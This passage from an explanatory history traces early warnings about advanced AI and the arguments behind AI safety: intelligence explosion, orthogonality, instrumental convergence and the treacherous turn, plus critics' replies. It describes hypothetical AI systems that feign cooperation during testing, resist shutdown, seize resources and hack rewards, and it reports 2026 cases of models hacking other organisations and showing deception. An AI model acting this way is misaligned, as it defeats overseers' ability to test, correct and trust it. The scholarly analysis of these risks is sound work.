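# Early Warnings about Advanced AI, and How They Shaped the Field of AI Safety

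## The early warnings in outline, 1951 to 2026

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The field took shape from about 2000, when nobody had built the machines it was concerned with or knew how to build them. By 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California had existed for 14 years and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for nine, and the Future of Life Institute opened that year. All three wanted, among other things, to stop AI from causing human extinction. At the time, no AI system could hold an open-ended conversation. The best programs recognised objects in photographs or learned to play Atari games, but none could do both. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) lists conversation among the skills of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI unveiled in 2020.

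Twelve years later, the heads of AI companies talk in similar terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). The puzzle is how a few people came to organise against such a danger when there was so little evidence of it.

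### What the terms mean

"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow sense. The older, narrow sense covers harm from losing control of very capable systems, which is what most early advocates had in mind. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces it to discussions, prominent from the mid-2000s, about machines that were still hypothetical. The term widened as companies put AI into use. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the science, also counts cyberattacks and disinformation by malicious people as safety problems. Lin and colleagues want to narrow the term somewhat, keeping "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. The ambiguity makes the field harder to measure, because a rise in papers or budgets labelled "AI safety" may not mean more work on the problem the early advocates described.

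Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Definitions differ on whose intentions count. The glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) names the developer's, while Burden allows those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment with the developer's intentions does not guarantee safety, because a system that does exactly what a reckless developer intends could do great damage. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a less demanding usage, in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it. Alignment research in this sense is hard to tell apart from ordinary product improvement.

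Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) requires human-level performance on "most cognitive work", while the 2024 interim report requires it on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Someone using the first definition can therefore announce AGI well before someone using the second. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

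An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is easily confused with loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the definition from the *International AI Safety Report*, under which loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That could happen without anyone dying. A terrorist with a biology laboratory could also kill millions using an AI system that obeyed every instruction. The early advocates mostly feared a loss of control that would also be an existential catastrophe.

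### Two forerunners

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, spoke about thinking machines twice on BBC radio around 1951. In *Can digital computers think?* (1951), broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May, he called the prospect of machines more intelligent than people remote but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would probably come within the next thousand years. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester, he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

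How seriously he meant this is debatable. He borrowed the picture of machines in control from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which is a satire, as the 2015 article *Mocking AI Panic* points out. Either way, his listeners had no reason to act on a danger with a thousand-year horizon.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based his warnings on programs that already existed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given time, but a fast machine can finish its task long before they do, when it is too late for their criticism to be useful. He also warned that a machine could follow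 its instructions with disastrous results. A bottle factory instructed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by filling warehouses with unwanted bottles, and a machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game left survival out. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

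In Wiener's examples, the machine pursues the objective its owner gave it, but the owner has specified that objective badly. Press accounts tend to obscure this. ABC News, for instance, summarises Wiener as warning that intelligent machines would seek to accomplish their own objectives. Most of what researchers now call alignment starts from the problem in Wiener's examples, which does not require the machine to have any will of its own.

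Between Wiener and the end of the century the idea passed through many hands. The British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 how machines that design better machines could bring about an "intelligence explosion", and in 1970 he proposed an association to think about the implications and the safeguards. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, collected these and a dozen other anticipations, several of them from science fiction, and concluded that the ideas grew gradually over decades and did not spring from a few great minds. (The name is the forum handle of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, so this is an insider playing down his own side's originality.)

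### The early advocates

The forerunners had no programme. The early advocates are the people who argued in public, before the end of 2015, that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that work on the problem should start at once. Eight of them come up repeatedly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was set up to build a "friendly" self-improving AI and only later worked on the dangers of an unfriendly one. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and gathered the arguments into the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and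 acquire resources, whatever its goal. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was one of the two main funders of the early organisations. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, names the investor Peter Thiel as the other.

The remaining four brought standing that the field had lacked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the concern from within AI research. In 2016 he and Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly and that nobody had yet solved it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking joined Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek in a statement that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December he told the BBC that AI would supersede humans. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX,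 spoke publicly about the danger in 2014 and backed the founding of OpenAI a year later.

Mainstream opinion had been dismissive of this line of thought. Burden recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed two prominent writers on runaway machine intelligence, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Rees also compared belief in a coming singularity, the supposed point at which technical progress becomes too fast to follow, to belief in the Rapture. The reaction was partly due to the field's close ties, until about 2012, to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. But the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in a 2004 book on catastrophes, and a later post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged his analysis to be apparently independent of Yudkowsky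 and Bostrom. This single case is weak evidence that the concern was not only the product of one subculture.

### A chronology, with three waves of attention

People outside the field have discussed AI risk widely in three periods: 2014 to 2015, around Bostrom's book; 2022 to 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT; and 2026. Many of the most vocal people in the latest period build the systems or used to. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own models had hacked into other organisations, in Anthropic's case during tests. By September a safety researcher leaving Anthropic was putting the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

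More warnings followed in November. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* opens with a post by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, warned of a high risk of losing control within three years. The business magazine Inc. Russia gives his September estimates as 4% within one year and 15% within three, and notes that he insists they are personal judgements. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports a third warning, from the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic, who put the risk to humanity by 2030 at 50%. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, because Christiano's are for a catastrophic loss of control and the departing researcher's for everyone's death, and they cover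 different periods.

| Date | Event | Wave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing says on BBC radio that machines may one day take control | | Turing |
| May 1960 | Wiener warns in *Science* about machines with badly chosen purposes | | Wiener |
| 1965 | Good describes an "intelligence explosion" | | lukeprog |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | | *Timeline of AI safety* |
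| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute | | Burden |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives" | | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears; Hawking and Musk speak out | First | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2015 | AI researchers and advocates meet in Puerto Rico; an open letter on AI follows the same themes | First | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Second | *Timeline of AI safety* |
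| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause in AI development | Second | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit | Second | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their own models | Third | ABC News |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Third | ABC News |
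| November 2026 | Wang, Christiano and Jurkovic issue separate warnings | Third | Common Dreams, Inc. Russia, Deccan Chronicle |

### Three meanings of "mainstream"

People often say that AI risk "went mainstream", and they give different dates because they have different audiences in mind.

For AI researchers, a reasonable marker is 2016, when Amodei and several co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It recast the subject as accidents in machine learning systems, such as harmful side effects and unsafe exploration, which ordinary researchers could work on without holding any view about superintelligence. The topic had become publishable, but most researchers did not necessarily share the fear. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was still publicly dismissive.

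Governments became involved later. The Obama administration looked into AI in 2016, but a clearer starting point is November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The summit also produced an ongoing review of the evidence. For its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel. Nominating an expert commits a government to very little, however. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, was still demanding that Congress rein in the leading AI companies, which suggests that Washington had done much more to acknowledge the risks than to legislate against them.

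Of the three groups, the general public is the hardest to assign a date. ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable AI system, and attention to the risks of AI grew at the same time. By September 2026 the subject was ordinary local news. A San Diego television station, for example, carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), an explanatory piece for viewers with no background. Such coverage is evidence of what editors think people will read, but finding out what people believe requires polls.

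By these dates, someone who warned about advanced AI in 2014 was two years ahead of the technical literature in machine learning and nine years ahead of the Bletchley declaration. Yudkowsky's institute was 16 years ahead of the literature and 23 years ahead of the declaration.

### Three questions, and the evidence for each

The published arguments of these people are the natural place to start in explaining why they raised the concern so early, because readers can check whether the case for beginning early was sound given what was known at the time. Surveys of AI researchers show how unusual the view was, though a minority view can be right. Interviews and field studies of the community reveal motives and habits of mind that the papers leave out, but people tend to explain their own past choices generously.

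Founding documents, open letters and grant records show who paid for what, and with what aim. Publication counts show when a topic grew, under whatever label researchers gave it. The advocacy's effect on today's research and policy is harder to establish, because these records don't show what would have happened without it. Burden credits both *Superintelligence* and the deep learning boom that began in 2012 with drawing money and talent into the field, and the boom would presumably have produced some safety research without Bostrom's writing.

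Tests on AI systems can help show whether the long run of warnings has strengthened or weakened the present ones, because a warning gains force if the behaviour it predicted turns up. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, thinks this has begun to happen. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) he says that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article cites early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. Polls can show whether public concern has risen or fallen, but rarely why. Experiments on repeated warnings can isolate the effect of a false alarm, but they work best for hazards like storms, which either arrive by a known hour or don't. It may take decades to learn whether a warning about superintelligence was right.

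## What the early arguments claimed, and the case for starting early

The early advocates could not point to a dangerous machine, so they reasoned about what a very capable one would do. Their case consists of five arguments that different people made between 1965 and 2014, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The argument for starting early is separate, because someone could think advanced AI extremely dangerous and still think 2014 was too soon to do anything useful about it.

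### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument is the oldest. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden).

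*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good developed the paper from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. He had already seen the danger by 1959, when, as lukeprog records, he wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

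Good made the argument in only a few sentences and left several assumptions unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled them out 45 years later in *The Singularity* (2010), though his quotation from Good stops just before the condition about docility. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three steps: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

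He supported the first step partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second step requires that people build AI by a method they can keep improving. Most software meets this condition, but biological reproduction doesn't, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a human brain may not meet it either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

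The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first generation of machines is 10% more capable than the system that designed it, and every later generation improves by 10% too, the 49th is more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. If the first gain is still 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, capability levels off about 21% above the starting point.

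Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thought it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue. He concluded only that the hypothesis deserved to be taken very seriously. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers did define them in the published paper, but only by comparison with human intelligence, and for most of the paper he assumed that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured across very different systems. He also offered a way to avoid this assumption. If a specific skill, such as programming, helps a system build systems that are better at the same skill, then that skill could explode even if "intelligence" doesn't refer to anything in particular.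 He left open whether the capacity to do science or win wars would rise with it.

Nothing in this argument makes the machines dangerous. For that, the early advocates needed a claim about what the machines would do.

### Drives that follow from almost any goal

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example is a robot built to play chess. In a ten-minute conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design such a robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

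He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether its designers built it from neural networks or logical rules. A powerful system can change its own software, and it has a reason to improve itself because a faster learning method would help in every later game of chess. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would spoil every later game, so the system also has a reason to make its goal explicit and protect it. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. More computing power and energy would help with chess, as with nearly everything else, and a goal concerned only with chess gives the system no reason to avoid taking them from people.

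Omohundro also argued, borrowing from economics, that such systems would pursue their goals consistently. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay to travel in a circle forever and never be better off. More generally, by the expected utility theorem, an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some fixed measure of outcomes, called its utility function. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect its own design would find and remove such weaknesses.

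He listed exceptions to goal protection. For example, a system might benefit from adding a desire for revenge to its goals if revealing that desire deterred rivals from attacking. He also saw that the details of the goal matter a great deal. If the designers tell the robot to maximise the number in its register of games won, it can increase that number without playing chess. AI researchers now call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

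The step from economics is the least secure. Nick Bostrom, who accepted most of Omohundro's conclusions, pointed out that an agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone able to exploit them, and that fixing them takes effort. Burden adds that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, don't obviously maximise any utility function. So intelligence does not require maximising one, and it is an open question whether very capable machines would come close to doing so.

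Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raises another objection to the chess robot example, arguing that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of their power supply or of a person reaching for the plug, and would not gain one by getting better at chess. But Omohundro's robot is a general planner with a model of the world and of itself, and chess is the goal it has been given. The objection therefore limits the argument to such systems, which nobody had built in 2008.

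### Intelligence does not settle goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis responds to a natural objection to Omohundro, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

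The thesis is easier to defend than it looks, because Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom argued that a machine could likewise plan brilliantly without being able to recognize moral facts, even if such facts exist and any fully rational being would act on them.

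Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether reason determines a person's values. David Hume thought that reason alone leaves them open, while Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion might bring what Chalmers called a "morality explosion." Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain. Someone who leans towards Kant has a reason to doubt that advanced AI would be dangerous, however good the hardware gets and whenever such AI arrives.

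Bostrom's claim is also weaker than some people who cite it suppose. As he says in a footnote, it means only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. It doesn't imply that any particular combination would be easy to build, or that the machines people actually build will have bad goals. Their goals will depend on how they are engineered.

The companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is a more careful version of Omohundro's drives. It holds that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five: preserving themselves, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He gave the example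 of tax returns, which most people file to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

On this view, giving a machine a modest goal does not make it safe. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might make them, check that there were really 32, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last. But if there was nothing the machine preferred to do, and checking used up nothing it valued, it would keep checking and acquiring the resources to do so.

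Each of the five aims holds only under certain conditions. Taking resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or faces equally powerful competitors, and Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood how the argument works when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has rivals. Self-preservation may matter little to software that can copy itself. The most alarming version of the thesis, in which a machine gathers resources without limit, applies mainly to a single agent with no serious opposition.

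### The difficulty of stating what people want

The fourth argument is that it is hard to give machines good goals, which matters if they pursue whatever goals their designers give them. Bostrom's *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) was early to argue that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so it was crucial that its designers give it motives friendly to people. Norbert Wiener had given examples of badly specified objectives in 1960, and science fiction had done so even earlier. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), as lukeprog notes, robots instructed to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist.

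Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine does what it was told in a way nobody intended. Burden works through some attempts to fix such instructions. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible may convert the Earth into a paperclip factory. Its designers can tell it to make one million and then shut down, but the machine may then count the paperclips endlessly. A machine told to solve world hunger might kill the hungry. Designers can patch each instruction, but they have to anticipate every loophole that a better planner might find, and paperclips are an easy case because nobody cares much about them.

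Telling the machine to respect human values in general creates other problems. Chalmers pointed out that a machine with the goal of fulfilling our values might change them into ones that are easier to fulfil. A machine that directly valued the things people value might compete with them for those things. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Burden observes that this was more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and that it left open questions such as how much agreement would be enough.

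Nate Soares and colleagues later studied a seemingly simpler answer, an off switch, and Burden summarises their result. If the designers assign too little value to shutdown, the system resists it, and if they assign too much, it behaves so badly that its overseers have to press the button. If they make the system indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown whenever a gamble fails. This result applies to machines that maximise a fixed utility function, which real systems may not do.

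Writing down a good goal and getting a machine to have it are also different problems. Chalmers noted in 2010 that if engineers program a machine to follow decision theory, they can set its utility function directly. If they produce it by learning or evolution, they control only the starting point, the learning procedure and the rewards, and have to hope that the right values come out. Learning was then one possible route among several, but developers now train their most capable systems this way, so the second case has become the more relevant one. A system trained on millions of books may understand very well what people want, but by the orthogonality thesis, that understanding alone doesn't give it the goal of providing what they want.

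### The treacherous turn

An engineer might accept these arguments and still propose testing the machine before releasing it. Chalmers similarly recommended that developers first create AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaves, and connect it to the real world only if it proves benign. He thought that nobody could confine a superintelligence this way for long, but that the method might work for its less capable predecessors.

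Bostrom argues that such a test can fail completely, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a weak AI cooperates, and does so better as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and begins to reshape the world according to its own goal. The simplest reason is that an AI that understood its situation would expect to be shut down or altered if it openly defied people while weak, so it would behave well for the time being.

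This can also happen without deception. Bostrom imagined an AI with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully. The goal was wrong from the start, but nobody noticed because the AI had lacked the means to pursue it harmfully.

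The consequence for testing is easiest to see in terms of probability. Suppose that a safe system always behaves well in the test, and that a treacherous one does too. The test result is then equally likely either way, so a developer who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of treachery should still think so after a thousand good results. The conclusion depends on the word "always". A system that was only fairly good at concealment would sometimes slip, and the slips would be evidence. Bostrom's story therefore requires a system that learns to hide its aims before it reveals them by clumsiness, and this was a guess about the order in which abilities appear. (Whether real systems follow that order is something only tests on them can show.)

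Critics quickly saw the weak points. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog that went through Bostrom's book chapter by chapter, predicted that they would attack some of his reasoning about doom, but allowed that his conclusion would be disturbing if he was right. Bostrom argued that good behaviour from an AI is no reassurance, which is bound to annoy people whose job is to produce that behaviour.

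### Arguments without machines

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows the structure of Bostrom's argument. A superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control; its intelligence does not determine its goals; and most goals give it the same intermediate aims. On the map, these premises support the thesis that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself a serious possibility. "Plausible default" means that one might well expect catastrophe if nobody does anything special to prevent it, which is compatible with a low probability of catastrophe once people do.

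The premises come from definitions, decision theory, and comparisons with evolution and human behaviour, so nobody had to look at a working system to argue from them. All of this was available decades before machine learning became useful. Good made his argument in 1965, and it would have been the same in 2005. A few people could therefore reach alarming conclusions very early, without access to a laboratory.

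The arguments were easy to dismiss for the same reason. Burden describes everything up to about 2000 as purely speculative, without the formal framework or observations needed to support such large claims, and calls the astronomer Martin Rees's scepticism at the time perfectly reasonable. The reasoning was not foreign to AI researchers. Burden notes that in the 2000s they were increasingly modelling their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. But they had no system on which to test a prediction like the treacherous turn. Chalmers complained that academics had largely ignored the subject and that most discussion had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. He suspected that its speculative flavour was the reason.

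Some of the resistance was less considered. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled expecting audiences to agree that there was a problem and start discussing how to design safe systems. Instead, in videos of some of his older lectures, people in the audience stand up, red in the face, and scream at him. He thought the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew. The logic is simple, but future machines may not satisfy its premises, and the audience may have been angry about those premises.

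The early advocates' timelines did not help their credibility. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. He reasoned that once machines did the research, computing speed would double after two years, then after one more, then after six months, and so on, reaching infinity in four years. He later marked the essay as obsolete. These errors don't weaken the arguments about goals and drives, but the forecasts were the only part of the case that a sceptical reader could check.

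### The case for starting early

In 1970, Good wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider the possibility. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

Later advocates gave several reasons for starting early. Safety research might take a long time, since nobody knew how to state human values or verify a machine's goals. The arrival date of advanced AI was also uncertain. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said the Singularity Institute did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur. Chalmers wrote the same year that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Finally, hardly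 anyone was working on the problem, so one more researcher could make more difference there than in a crowded field.

The last reason to start early is that the rules and habits around a technology become harder to change as it matures. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma this creates. Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but usually doesn't yet know what needs changing. By the time it knows, companies and customers depend on the technology as it is. Bostrom described a similar problem in his account of the treacherous turn. Anyone who still raises the alarm when success seems near faces large industries with a stake in the outcome, and researchers who have put too much into the project to pull back. Such a person also faces a record of earlier alarmists who "repeatedly" turned out to be wrong. Bostrom evidently expected early warnings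 to make later ones harder to believe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the reasons combine. Suppose that safety research needs 15 years, and that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2025 to 2065. Research that begins in 2014 is ready in 2029, four years into that 40-year window, so the chance that dangerous AI arrives first is 4/40, or 10%. If research begins in 2025, it is ready in 2040, 15 years into the window, and the chance rises to 15/40, or 37.5%.

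This overstates the benefit of starting early, because it treats a year of work in 2014 as equal to a year of work on real systems. Suppose instead that each year of work before 2022 is worth half as much, since the systems to study did not yet exist. The eight years from 2014 to 2022 then count as four, the remaining 11 years of work last until 2033, and the chance of being late rises to 20%.

| Research begins | Value of work before 2022 | Ready in | Chance of being late |
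|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Full | 2029 | 10% |
| 2014 | Half | 2033 | 20% |
| 2014 | None | 2037 | 30% |
| 2022 | Does not apply | 2037 | 30% |
| 2025 | Does not apply | 2040 | 37.5% |

Each year of delay within the window raises the chance of being late by 2.5 percentage points. Counted at half value, the eight early years of work lower that chance from 30% to 20%, which is worthwhile if the work is cheap and being late is a disaster. But if being late led to catastrophe only one time in 20, starting in 2014 at full value instead of 2025 would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1.4 percentage points, or not at all if the arguments about goals and drives are wrong.

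The example also leaves out staffing and training. A late start with ten times the staff might finish sooner than an early start with a handful of people, which weakens the case for hurrying. But early work also trains the people who would lead the larger effort, and estimating the value of each early result would miss that benefit.

### Hanson, Karnofsky and Ng

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might produce a system able to improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps in days. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to a primate brain gave one species control of the planet. Hanson replied that economic growth had accelerated sharply twice before, with farming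 and with industry, and that each time the gains came from many innovations that spread by trade and copying. He saw no reason why one machine in one laboratory should make enough of the key discoveries alone.

Hanson still thought another economic acceleration was likely, probably through computer emulations of human brains, with the economy doubling in months or less. His objection applies to one form of the danger, takeover by a single system. The most alarming version of instrumental convergence depends on such a system having no serious rivals, and on his view it would have them. The objection does not affect orthogonality or the difficulty of stating values. It does matter for timing, because if many imperfect systems spread gradually, researchers would have something to study, and theoretical work done in advance would be less valuable.

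The same disagreement underlies another exchange. Hanson argued in 2009 that it mattered more for AI systems to be law-abiding than to share human values. Chalmers replied that a system much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. His reply is strong if one system or group of systems has pulled far ahead, but much weaker in the world Hanson envisioned, where many systems of comparable power all need contracts and property rights to be respected.

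Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. He disputed the danger, arguing that people could build advanced AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A tool of this kind has no goal in the world to protect, so Omohundro's drives would not arise. He also thought that, even if the danger was real, the Institute's plan was itself dangerous, because any very powerful machine built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would do terrible harm if the theory contained a mistake.

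Yudkowsky replied that summer that the line between tools and agents was less clear than it looked. When a program searches for the best plan to cure cancer, the dangerous step is the search itself, because people shown the plan may be unable to tell what else it would do. Chalmers had already considered AI that answers questions without having goals of its own. He thought it was a useful first step that would not last, because someone would eventually build a more autonomous kind. Karnofsky's objection still matters as an argument about the order of events. If tools come first, people might use them to study the safety of agents, and some of the theoretical work of the 2000s would have been premature.

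He complained, too, that the Institute's scenario required many separate claims to be true at once. The arithmetic is on his side as far as it goes, since five independent claims with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all being true. But the claims are not independent, and a different set of events could lead to the same disaster. His remaining doubts concerned the Institute's competence, which matters to a donor and has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. (He later changed his mind about much of this.)

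The most famous objection came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Unlike Hanson and Karnofsky, he did not dispute the danger itself, and he allowed that there might be killer robots in the far future. His objection was about timing, and the Mars comparison contains two separate points about it.

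One objection is that the problem is far off. If the window in the example ran from 2100 to 2140, work could start on any date in the table with no chance of being late. But Ng's argument requires confidence that the window is that distant. If the nearer window has even a 25% chance of being right, starting in 2025 still has a 9% chance of being late, against 2.5% for starting in 2014. Stuart Russell replied that Ng's comparison was a poor one anyway, because the AI industry was spending heavily to reach the equivalent of Mars. He said the situation was more like planning to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

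The other point is that nobody could do productive work on overpopulation before anyone had set foot on the planet. Russell's reply doesn't answer this point, which is about research methods and would hold even if the ships were nearly ready. In the example, it would mean discounting all work before 2022 to nothing. The researchers who began in 2014 would then have been no better prepared than those who began in 2022, and their funders would have done better to save the money.

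## What AI researchers thought, from surveys and their own accounts

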